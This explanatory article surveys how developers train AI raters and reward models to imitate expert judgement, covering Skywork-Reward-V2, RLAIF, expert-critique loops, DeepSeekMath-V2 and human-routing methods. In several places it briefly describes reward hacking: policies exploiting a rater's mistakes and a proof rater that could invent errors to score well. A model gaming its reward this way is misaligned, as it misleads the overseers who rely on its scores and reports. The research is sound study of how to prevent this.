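| Language model given principles | General rules | An interpretation of the rules, and a balance between them | A verdict or a probability |

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a trained language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, r. The model reads the question with one answer at a time. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the loss

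−ln P(B preferred to A)

where B is the answer the experts preferred, and P comes from the usual formula for raters' choices, with the model's scores as the qualities and b = 1. If the model gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.2, it is in effect giving B a 38 per cent chance of being the better answer, and the loss is 0.97. Once training has put B one point ahead, the chance is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31.

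The label doesn't include the doctors' reason for preferring B. A was longer, so the model could just as well learn that doctors dislike long answers. Thousands of varied labels will rule out most such explanations. With only a few dozen, the model's earlier training largely determines which explanation it learns.

A prompted language model needs no new training. The developer writes instructions, adds some pairs of answers that the experts have judged, and asks the model which answer in a new pair is better. Shuffling the order of the two answers is sensible, because a model may favour whichever comes first. If one example shows the doctors rejecting a different dangerous combination of drugs, the model can probably apply the lesson to ibuprofen and warfarin, but the information that those two are dangerous together comes from the model's original training. Experts can correct this kind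 of rater in minutes by changing the examples, but they can't easily show it thousands of cases at once.

With a rubric, the experts decide in advance what matters. The rater checks each criterion and computes

score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where w is a criterion's weight and m is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the doctors give 5 points for a warning about bleeding, 3 for referring the person to a pharmacist or doctor, and 2 for plain language. Answer B scores 1, and answer A, which has only the plain language, scores 0.2. The score is easy to inspect, but a dangerous mistake that no doctor thought to list costs an answer nothing.

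Experts can also explain their verdicts in writing. A doctor might write that A is unsafe because of the bleeding risk and that its length is irrelevant. The developer then trains a language model to reproduce such explanations word by word, each followed by the verdict. Given a new pair, the model writes an explanation before it chooses. One sentence from the doctor can rule out a misreading that would otherwise take many verdicts to correct, though explanations take the doctor longer to produce. The model may also learn to write like a doctor well before it can reason like one. Some developers ask the experts only for verdicts and reward the model whenever its own reasoning reaches the right one. This takes less of the experts' time, but they no longer supply the reasoning.

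General principles require the least work from experts but leave the most to the model's own knowledge and judgment. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using a short list of principles, then trained it on the improved versions. The trained model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model used one of the principles to choose the less harmful answer in each pair. Anthropic used the probabilities behind these choices as labels, so a pair might count as 80 to 20 in favour of one answer. It trained a reward model on these labels and on human labels for helpfulness. Given a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer", a model would probably choose B in the warfarin example, but only because it already knew about the drugs.

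Developers often use a slow rater to train a fast one, as Anthropic did here. A language model that reads examples and writes out its reasons takes a lot of compute to run on every output in a long training run. It can instead label a large set of comparisons once, and a reward model trained on those labels can then score new outputs quickly.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 from start to finish

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system in unusual detail. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, wanted to train small reward models on 40 million preference comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99 per cent of the comparisons contained text written by language models. Each had a label marking the better answer, but many of the labels were wrong, so the team had to work out which ones to trust.

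It began with about 80,000 comparisons from an earlier Skywork dataset and then worked in rounds:

1. Language models describe each comparison. They name the type of task, say whether the choice is objective and how controversial it is, list the qualities the user wants, and write a guideline for judging that particular case.
2. Human annotators read the description and judge a small share of the comparisons. These are the "gold" labels.
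3. Language models judge a larger share, which produces the "silver" labels. For each comparison, they see up to eight similar ones with gold labels. Several models answer, each more than once, and the team combines their answers.
4. The team trains a reward model on the silver labels and tests it on the gold ones.
5. The team looks for new comparisons that resemble those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and the next round starts with these.

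The number of new comparisons the team fetches in step 5 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the correct answer in a gold comparison. If p is 0.5 or less, the team fetches eight similar comparisons. Otherwise it fetches 8(1 − p), rounded up. For example, it fetches four if the model is correct but unsure (p = 0.6), and only one if the model is correct and confident (p = 0.95).

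The reward model in this loop learned from AI labels. The human labels served instead as examples for the language models to follow and as a test of whether the reward model had learned the right thing.

Eight rounds produced just under a million labelled comparisons. The next stage filtered the tens of millions that remained, without human involvement. The team kept a public label if a reward model trained only on the human labels agreed with it, and so did either the best reward model from the eight rounds or the language-model judges. About 26 million comparisons were left at the end. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86 per cent of the labels the system had kept and 92 per cent of those it had reversed. When an older pair of Skywork reward models was used as the filter instead, the figures were 71 and 60 per cent respectively.

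Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labeling over roughly nine months. Some were the paper's authors, who volunteered without pay. The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Over 39 weeks, that comes to 78,000 to 117,000 labels for $8,000 to $82,000, or about one human label for every 220 to 330 comparisons in the final set. The cost of running the language models is extra. If specialists at $110 an hour had spent five minutes on every label, the human labeling would have cost between $700,000 and $1.1 million.

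### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues tested what each part of the system contributed, using an early version with 16 million comparisons. They scored each reward model by its average accuracy on public benchmarks, most of which test whether the model can pick the better of two answers.

| Labels used for training | Score after round 1 | Score after round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels, unchecked | 70.5 | 72.2 |
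| Labels filtered by AI without human guidance | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Labels filtered with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected labels with the verdict reversed | 77.0 | 83.0 |

More data barely helped unless someone had checked it. In the later, large-scale stage, the team added another 12 million unchecked comparisons, and the model did not improve. But about 290,000 comparisons from the checked set were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

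Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of a single round separately. When language models filtered the new data on their own, the score rose by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points, less than direct human work but at almost no extra cost.

The annotators' information and tools mattered as much as the fact that they were human. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, a doubtful gain because the batches of data used for this test differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had the language models' descriptions of each case, and 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run code. They could also consult leading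 chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. Developers may therefore gain little from paying experts without giving them time or tools to check anything.

In another test, the team had different raters judge the gold comparisons again and counted how often their verdicts matched the original ones. The results give a rough idea of how much of an AI rater's judgement comes from the model and how much from the people it imitates.

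| Rater | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, shown similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the language models already agreed with the annotators well above chance before they saw any examples, though much less on subjective questions. The comparison with unaided people favours the AI rater, because the original annotators had worked with AI descriptions and AI tools, which made their judgements easier for similar models to match. The examples also came from the same collection as the test, so the score in the last row may be higher than it would be on new kinds of question.

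The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model. An experimental version that was also trained on reversed labels averaged 88.6. Style also affected the new model's judgments less. In one benchmark, the hardest cases pair a correct answer with a wrong one that is better presented. The older model's accuracy fell from 80 per cent on ordinary cases to 54 per cent on these, while the new model's fell from 95 to 86.5 per cent.

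It is less clear how well the recipe would work for a panel of doctors or lawyers, because Skywork's annotators were not specialists. The team admitted that some comparisons required expertise in the field, and it left those to language models with search tools because it didn't want to pay for experts. Annotators also worked on objective, uncontroversial cases first and threw out any comparison they could not decide. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it removes the cases for which a developer most wants a trusted panel.

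The language models in the study are also old. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at this scale, and thought that better models might eventually do the filtering without help. Today's models would probably do better alone than the 0.1-point gain suggests, but someone would still have to show them a particular panel's standard where it differs from common opinion.

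### What leading developers have disclosed

Large developers publish much less about their raters than Skywork did, but several have described the general design. They tend to use more than one kind of rater. In its 2025 report on the Qwen3 models, Alibaba listed three sources of reward: fixed rules for work that a program can check, a language model that compares the answer with a reference answer, and, for questions with no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences.

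Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described a model that judges its own outputs by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. Some rubrics state the general qualities Moonshot wanted, others are meant to block known tricks for gaining reward, and its data team wrote more for particular kinds of request. Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers as the policy improved, hoping that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to ones that nobody can check. The checkable tasks in effect replace some of the expert labels.

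In December 2024, OpenAI disclosed a rater that judges by written principles, as part of its work on "deliberative alignment". The rater was a language model that read the company's safety policies and scored how well answers followed them. The model being trained had learned the text of the same policies. OpenAI hid that model's private reasoning from the rater, so that training would not push the model to write reasoning that merely looked good.

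Anthropic has kept the written-principles approach and made the principles much longer. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the behaviour the company wants and explains the reasons for it. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. Here the AI mainly imitates the judgement of the people who wrote the constitution, which they express as an argument that the model has to interpret case by case.

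Some evidence supports giving a model reasons during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. A model trained directly on situations like those in a test of misbehaviour did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to almost nothing. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. These models were learning how to act, whereas a rater only judges what others have done. If raters learn in a similar way, a developer with 100 hours of a doctor's time might do better to ask for fewer verdicts and more explanation.

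## How much expert feedback does the imitation save?

An AI rater can replace nearly all the human labels when it only has to match ordinary raters. Matching experts is harder, and the most detailed measurements come from an experiment that used a stronger AI in place of the expert.

### Matching ordinary raters

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Google's PaLM 2 model labelled pairs of summaries without special training for the task. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on these labels to the starting model's 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a policy trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they chose each half the time. The two kinds of training also worked about equally well for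 helpful conversation. On requests that invited harmful answers, people judged 88 per cent of the AI-trained policy's replies harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the policy trained on human labels.

At 2023 prices, an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label cost $0.67. The human figure is what Google Cloud charged for ordinary annotation, so it excludes the cost of training raters and experts' higher rates.

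A reward model trained on the AI labels picked the summary people preferred 74 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for one trained on human labels. A rater can therefore agree less with people and still train an equally good policy, at least on an easy task. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not help.

PaLM 2 could already recognise a decent summary, so it was not really imitating people. Showing it examples of good judgements did not improve its agreement with people on summaries, and when the instructions were detailed, eight examples reduced that agreement from 77 to 70 per cent. A panel of specialists may apply a standard that the model has not already learned. Lee and colleagues wrote that in fields such as medicine and law, carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

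A very small model can also do the labelling if it first learns from people. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on half of 100,000 comparisons by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and had it label the other half. A larger model scored 4.84 on a separate reward model's scale when trained on these labels, and 4.63 when trained on the crowdworkers' labels for the same pairs. When the small model had learned from only a sixteenth of the comparisons (about 6,250), the larger model scored 4.31 with the small model's labels and 4.37 with the crowdworkers'.

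The result is surprising because the small model's labels matched the crowdworkers' on only 60.6 per cent of pairs. To compare its errors with random ones, Tao and Li reversed 39.4 per cent of the human labels at random. The score fell to 3.91, so the small model's errors did much less damage than the same number of random ones. The small model's errors were mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little harm. In 44 per cent of the disagreements, the separate reward model scored the small model's choice higher than the crowdworker's.

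No humans judged the final answers in this study, though GPT-4 also rated the two kinds of policy about equal. The crowdworkers' labels were also a weak standard for comparison, because Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with them.

Developers can also use people for the harder cases. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had an AI label public sets of chat and summary comparisons. They sent the ones it had probably got wrong to people, who were again ordinary raters. The result was as accurate as a fully human-labelled set and needed 6 to 7 per cent of the human work.

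### Learning from an expert's critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, came much closer to testing Freedman's suggestion of imitating a small trusted group. Their method is a loop:

1. An AI rater scores the policy's outputs, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn higher scores.
2. From time to time, the expert scores a small sample of outputs. If the expert's scores have begun to fall, training stops, because the policy is now exploiting the rater's mistakes.
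3. The expert writes critiques of fresh outputs from the current policy.
4. The developers use the critiques to update the rater, and training continues.

In one task, the policy was Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, which wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, in enough detail for someone to carry it out in about a week. The rater started as a copy of the policy's model. The expert was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored it out of 100.

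Ye and Benton measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

All three scores come from the expert, not the AI rater. To find the best score, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 80 per cent of the gap for stories means an improvement of about 31 points. The best score depends partly on when they chose to stop this training, which they did by hand once the outputs had become too alike.

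The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered, and how many times fewer expert judgements it used than direct training.

| Method | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: saving | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained rater | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Rater with rubrics, updated each round | up to 35% | 50 times | about 35% | 30 times |
| Rater fine-tuned on 3,000 critiques, plus 1,500 each round | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |
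| Rater fine-tuned on 20,000 critiques, plus 10,000 each round | 100% | 3 times | not tried | – |

The untrained rater received the same instructions as the expert but no examples of the expert's judgement. The figures for this rater are the best expert scores that the policy reached before those scores began to fall. A developer who never consulted an expert would not know when to stop training, and could easily end up with a lower score.

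The model playing the expert looked at ten outputs, each with the expert's critique and the rater's own, and wrote a rubric to help the rater judge more like the expert. It wrote 20 such rubrics for the stories. Ye and Benton tested each one against the expert's scores on 800 outputs and combined the best three. The whole run used roughly 3,000 expert judgements, most of them to choose between rubrics and check the policy, and very few to write the rubrics.

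Rubrics helped with the stories, but nearly all of the gain came before the second update. After that, the policy had changed in ways the rater could not judge properly, even with new instructions. Haiku could already judge plans fairly well, and the rater with rubrics did no better on them than the untrained rater. The thirtyfold saving in the table therefore did not come from imitation.

Putting five of the expert's critiques in the rater's prompt worked worse than using a rubric, because the policy learned to exploit the rater sooner. Giving the rater separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35 per cent of the gap, using around 5,000 expert judgements, but the same approach did not improve the plans.

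### Why the critiques mattered

Fine-tuning, which changes the rater itself and not just its instructions, worked far better. The rater learned to write the expert's whole critique, followed by the score. Training on only a few examples made the Qwen rater agree with the expert less than it had before training. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a large first batch of examples. The smallest they used was 3,000.

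Later rounds mattered too. In one test with the stories, the original policy was trained again with raters saved from different rounds. Training with the second- or third-round rater closed the whole gap, but training with the first-round rater, which had been given only critiques of the untrained policy's stories, did not.

They also trained a rater to predict only the expert's scores, using as many judgements as the largest set in the table. This rater is close to an ordinary reward model. In every round, the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of training, whereas the rater trained on full critiques lasted much longer. Each update restored the scores-only rater's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

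The reverse experiment left out the expert's scores. The rater read a critique, used it to write its own judgement of the story, and then trained on that judgement without seeing the critique. This closed about 80 per cent of the gap, as much as when the rater also saw the scores. Developers may therefore not need to ask experts to score short stories, which many experts would find hard to do consistently.

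### What the saving would mean for a human panel

The paper counts judgements rather than hours, and writing a critique takes longer than giving a score. Suppose an expert needs five minutes to read and score a story, or 20 minutes if they also write a critique. The reported ratios imply about 150,000 scores for direct training and 7,500 critiques for the fine-tuned rater that needs the least expert feedback.

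| | Direct training on scores | Fine-tuned rater |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgements | 150,000 | 7,500 |
| Hours of work | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| Cost at $110 an hour | $1.4 million | $275,000 |
| Time for 20 experts at 30 hours a week | 21 weeks | 4 weeks |

On these assumptions, using a twentieth of the judgements saves four-fifths of the labour. That is still a large saving, and a four-week project is realistic for a small panel. But 7,500 critiques is a lot of expert work for one narrow task, and each later round of 1,500 would delay training by most of a week.

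Real experts could also be harder to imitate. Opus was a single expert and fairly consistent, with scores that varied by 4 or 5 points when it graded the same story again. Members of a human panel disagree with each other and may rely on experience that they cannot easily put into words. The rater in the plans experiment also came from the same company as its expert, so the two may judge plans by similar standards. That could partly explain why the untrained Haiku did so much better than the untrained Qwen, though Haiku is also a stronger model.

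Recovering 100 per cent of the gap means that Opus rated the results as highly as those from direct training. This doesn't show that the experiments were worth running or that people would enjoy the stories.

Ye and Benton tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. They found bigger differences between methods than between repeated runs, so the advantage of fine-tuning over rubrics is probably real. The difference between 80 and 100 per cent on the stories is less certain, because they attribute it mainly to training that became unstable in later rounds, which they think better settings might have prevented.

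### When does an imperfect rater still help?

An AI rater can be useful without matching the expert's scores. Ye and Benton derived a simple condition for when training a model on the rater's scores should also raise the scores the expert gives it.

In their kind of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage, A, is its score compared with the average for that prompt. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If π(y) is the probability that the policy writes output y, one small step changes it by roughly

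Δπ(y) = η × π(y) × A_rater(y)

where η is the size of the step. The expert's average score is the sum of π(y) × R_expert(y) over all outputs, where R_expert is the expert's score. Replacing π with Δπ gives the change in that average:

Δ(expert's average) ≈ η × average of [R_expert(y) × A_rater(y)]

The rater's advantages for a prompt add up to zero, so subtracting the expert's average score from R_expert doesn't alter the result. That turns R_expert into the expert's own advantage:

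Δ(expert's average) ≈ η × average of [A_expert(y) × A_rater(y)]

The right-hand side is positive whenever the two sets of advantages are positively correlated. For example, suppose the policy writes four stories on one topic, each equally likely.

| Story | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Rater's score | Rater's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | +15 | 80 | +15 | 225 |
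| 2 | 60 | +5 | 60 | −5 | −25 |
| 3 | 50 | −5 | 70 | +5 | −25 |
| 4 | 40 | −15 | 50 | −15 | 225 |

The average product is 100 and the correlation is 0.8. With η = 0.001, one step would raise the expert's average score by 0.1 points, even though the rater puts stories 2 and 3 in the wrong order. The rater also scores stories ten points too high on average, but this doesn't matter because training only compares stories on the same topic.

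This explains how an untrained rater can improve a policy at all. It also lets developers compare raters before training. When Ye and Benton built several raters in the same way, those with a higher correlation usually improved the policy more. Measuring the correlation accurately took about 1,000 expert judgements.

In practice, the expert's scores sometimes fell in the later rounds with rubrics even though the correlation was positive. A related estimate, based on the actual changes to the policy's parameters, predicted gains at most steps even while the expert's scores were falling. Around step 560 of one run, it correctly predicted a fall but greatly underestimated its size.

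The formula describes a single small step from the current policy. After many steps, the policy produces outputs on which nobody has measured the correlation, and in these experiments the correlation declined during training. Ye and Benton also suggest that quality can collapse much faster than it improves, for instance when stories suddenly become incoherent or far too long. A fault like this in only a few sampled outputs barely affects the average, but training with a rater that rewards the fault will soon make it common.

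### Studies with real experts

Without any expert guidance, language models in 2025 were not good enough to replace specialists. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested leading models on five datasets from three specialist fields and found that they did worse than human experts. Having a model reason step by step, or combining several of its answers, helped little and sometimes made the results worse, but letting several models discuss a case helped. Newer models would probably do better, but these results show why the finding that AI labels worked as well as human labels on summaries does not carry over to expert work.

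*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports some of the largest savings with human experts, from Google's advertising business. Krause and Chang trained small models to recognise ads that break Google's rules, such as clickbait. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. In the new method, a language model sorted the ads, and experts then judged pairs that looked alike but had different labels. After five or six rounds, the experts had supplied about 250 training labels for the harder of two tasks and 400 for the easier one, plus 150 to 250 for testing.

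The table shows how well a model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The model did better with 250 to 400 times fewer labels, though it still performed well below the experts. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did about equally well with either kind of label. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's own systems, for which the report gives no detailed results.

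The expert labels were more accurate than the crowd's, but they also covered carefully chosen borderline ads, and about 40 per cent of them were violations, compared with 5 per cent of the crowd's. Crowdworkers might also have done better if they had labelled the same ads. The comparison therefore shows how much the whole method saves, but not how much of that saving comes from expertise.

Krause and Chang also found that expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts' agreement with each other was above 0.8. The physicians in HealthBench would score only about 0.36 on the same scale. A few hundred labels may be enough to teach a fairly clear advertising policy, but would probably be too few where experts disagree this much.

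Mathematical proofs suit imitation better because mathematicians can usually settle whether a step is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 if the proof was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a rater to find the errors in a proof and predict the expert's score.

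This rater could earn full marks by giving a bad proof a low score, even if it invented the errors it listed. The experts therefore also graded some of its explanations, and DeepSeek trained a second model to predict those grades. Rewarding the rater for sound explanations raised their average quality from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model, without making the scores less accurate. As with the short stories, the experts' feedback on reasoning was useful in addition to their scores.

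DeepSeek then used the two models to label new proofs:

1. The rater examines each proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever it reports an error, the second model checks several times whether the error is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the confirmed reports give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label. If nobody can confirm any error, the proof gets full marks.
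4. The remaining proofs go to human experts, or DeepSeek discards them.

The second step adds reliability because checking a reported error is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. Experts still graded the finished system's best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

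DeepSeek's experts did most of their work early, when the rater still had to learn their standard. A more recent study, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), suggests that experts can also save time by leaving the writing of instructions to a model. Language models used a small amount of expert input on difficult cases to revise a codebook, a written guide to labelling each kind of item. The revised codebook led to better labels than one the experts had written by hand. Having the experts edit or approve the revisions did not appear to be the best use of their time.

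## Which cases should still go to the experts?

DeepSeek sent its mathematicians the proofs that its two models could not settle. A developer could instead send experts a random sample, cases where raters disagree, cases that resemble the AI rater's past mistakes, or cases where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### What each rule misses

Suppose an AI rater judges 10,000 pairs of answers. It is unsure about 1,000 of them and gets 30 per cent of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 2 per cent wrong. Experts who judge the 1,000 unsure cases will correct 300 mistakes, compared with about 48 if they judge 1,000 cases chosen at random. But they won't see the 180 mistakes the rater made when it was confident.

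Confident mistakes can also do more harm than mistakes on unsure cases. A rater that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin will pick the wrong answer every time the question comes up. But many unsure cases are pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, and Tao and Li found that a wrong choice in such pairs does little damage.

Asking several AI raters can expose a confident mistake if at least one of them judges the case correctly, but not if they all make the same mistake. When human experts disagree, one more opinion may not help, especially if they disagree about the standard rather than the facts. Looking for cases that resemble past errors, as Skywork did, works only after someone has found the first error of that kind.

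A rule based on cost would send a case to an expert whenever

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > price of the expert's judgement

At the earlier estimate of $9.17 for an expert comparison, a case in this example is worth sending to an expert if a mistake would cost more than about $31 when the AI rater is unsure, or more than about $460 when it is confident. But someone has to estimate the cost of a mistake before an expert sees the case. If an AI does this, a rater with no information about the drug interaction will probably also classify the question as harmless.

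Random selection can find any kind of mistake, but the experts spend most of their time on cases the AI got right. It also tends to miss rare mistakes. A mistake that occurs in one output in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of turning up in 1,000 random checks.

### Paying for an answer only when it could change a decision

Freedman and colleagues treat the question as one of planning. They call their problem a hidden utility bandit, after the "bandit" problems in which a gambler must work out which slot machine pays best. It has these parts:

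- a set of items I, each with a quality U(i) that the learner cannot see;
- a set of choices C, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities D;
- raters, each with a known reliability β (the b of the earlier formula) and a known fee f;
- Q, the probability that a rater will be given any particular pair to compare; and
- γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

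At each step t, the learner does one of two things. It can make a choice from C, in which case it sees the resulting item and earns that item's quality without being told what it is. Or it can pay a rater to compare two items. If u_t is the quality earned or the fee paid (as a negative number), the aim is to maximise the expected value of

u_0 + γu_1 + γ²u_2 + …

In the main example, a system recommends AI conferences to a PhD student, who reads one paper a day. For this student, papers on applications have a relevance of 8, papers on benchmarks 5, and papers on theory 1. The system isn't given these numbers. On any day it can either recommend a conference or have a professor compare two types of paper. The comparison is free, but the student reads no paper that day.

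| Conference | Applications | Benchmarks | Theory | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

ICLR is the best choice here, but if application papers had a relevance of 6 instead of 8, ICML would be better, with an average of 5.2 to ICLR's 5.0. The system therefore has to learn how much more relevant application papers are than benchmark papers, not just that they are more relevant.

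A nearly perfect professor's answers don't reveal how large the gap between two papers is. The most reliable of the three professors in the example has β = 50, and would prefer the application paper practically every time whether the gap was 3 points or 1. A professor with β = 0.5 would prefer it 82 per cent of the time if the gap was 3 and 62 per cent if it was 1, so a few dozen answers would usually show which gap is right. A rater can also be too noisy to reveal the gap in practice. The example's middle professor has β = 0.01, which makes the two figures 50.75 and 50.25 per cent, and telling those apart would take tens of thousands of answers. The third professor, with β = 0, answers at random whatever the gap.

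This works only if each rater's reliability is known. Freedman and colleagues estimate it from how often each rater picks the worse item when all the raters compare the same pair.

Their learner, Active Teacher Selection, tracks the probability of each combination of qualities and conference contents. Before each step, it simulates what might follow from each available action. It asks a professor only when the answer seems likely to improve later recommendations by more than the cost of asking.

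They tested it on 20 versions of the conference task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each. They compared it with systems that mixed random recommendations with questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stuck to their best guess. It earned more reward than these systems and estimated the papers' relevance more accurately. The systems that explored for 100 or 200 steps found the best conference about as often, but spent more time asking. When the learner could decide when to ask but was assigned a random professor, it typically failed to find the best conference.

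The comparison with the fixed schedules is not entirely fair, because those systems always asked the middle professor, who, with β = 0.01, would pick an application paper over a theory paper only 52 per cent of the time. Some of the advantage may come from access to a better professor.

In a second simulation, the learner chose among Covid vaccines, and the "raters" were tests costing from $1.20 for a symptom survey to $62 for a laboratory test. The learner identified the best vaccine with few tests. A system that assigned vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward because it had no testing costs, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

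These are very small problems, with three kinds of item, three choices and three raters. The method tracks a list of possible qualities for each item, and nobody can write such a list for everything a language model might say. It also gives raters random pairs, so it chooses when to get feedback and from which rater, but not which cases the rater sees.

### Looking for labels that don't fit

Chatbot developers face the opposite problem, with many thousands of cases and usually one pool of raters. In one common approach, people label selected comparisons, an AI labels the rest, and the policy trains on both. Ding and colleagues credit this division to *Hybrid Preferences* by Miranda and colleagues (2025), which covers routing cases between human and AI feedback.

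Xu and colleagues, whose method needed only 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels, choose the cases as follows:

1. A language model labels every comparison.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then uses it to score the same comparisons. For each one, the developer subtracts the score of the answer labelled worse from the score of the answer labelled better.
3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern, so it stays. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the pattern, and the developer reverses it without asking anyone. People judge the cases just above these, where the reward model sees little difference or mildly disagrees with the label.
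4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that fit best. The developer leaves out the doubtful ones in between, and the process repeats.

If the language model consistently makes the same mistake, the wrong labels become part of the pattern and get large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues therefore also have people check a small sample of the best-fitting labels, fewer than one in 1,000 of all the comparisons. That is enough to notice if the language model has misunderstood the task, but not to find a mistake confined to one subject.

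With this method, a reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent on chat comparisons and from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent on summaries. The starting figure for chat is the accuracy of GPT-4o's own labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's.

| Labels used to train the policy | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
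| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random cases | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus the same number on targeted cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each targeted human label added about 16 times as much accuracy as a random one for chat, and five times as much for summaries. But targeting does not explain all of this difference. In a separate test that started from a weaker model's labels, Xu and colleagues kept the targeting but no longer repeated human labels or left out doubtful ones. After five rounds, accuracy on chat rose only from 75.0 to 75.8 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the full method. The random baseline apparently used neither step, so it might have done much better with them.

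The "human" labels were also unusually consistent. Xu and colleagues thought that many of the public labels were wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the ones it disagreed with, 25 per cent for chat and 20 per cent for summaries. They then treated the result as the truth. A policy trained on the altered labels did better than one trained on the originals, but the method was still being tested on its ability to recover labels that a reward model had helped to produce, and a panel of doctors would be less consistent than those labels.

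### Setting a limit on errors

A developer can't tell from any of this how many mistakes remain. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an acceptable error rate and look for the cheapest way to stay within it. Their system has a fast model, a slower model that reasons at length, and a human. It gives each case an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, based on the probabilities the fast model assigned to the words of its own answer. The fast model handles cases that score up to a first threshold, the slower model handles those above it and up to a second, and the human handles the rest.

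To set the thresholds, the developer first collects human labels on a random sample of cases, then calculates the error rate on that sample for every pair of thresholds and adds a margin for sampling error. The system uses the cheapest pair whose total is below the limit. Zeng and colleagues proved that the true error rate will be within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The guarantee still holds if the uncertainty score is poor, but the system then sends more cases to people, which costs more.

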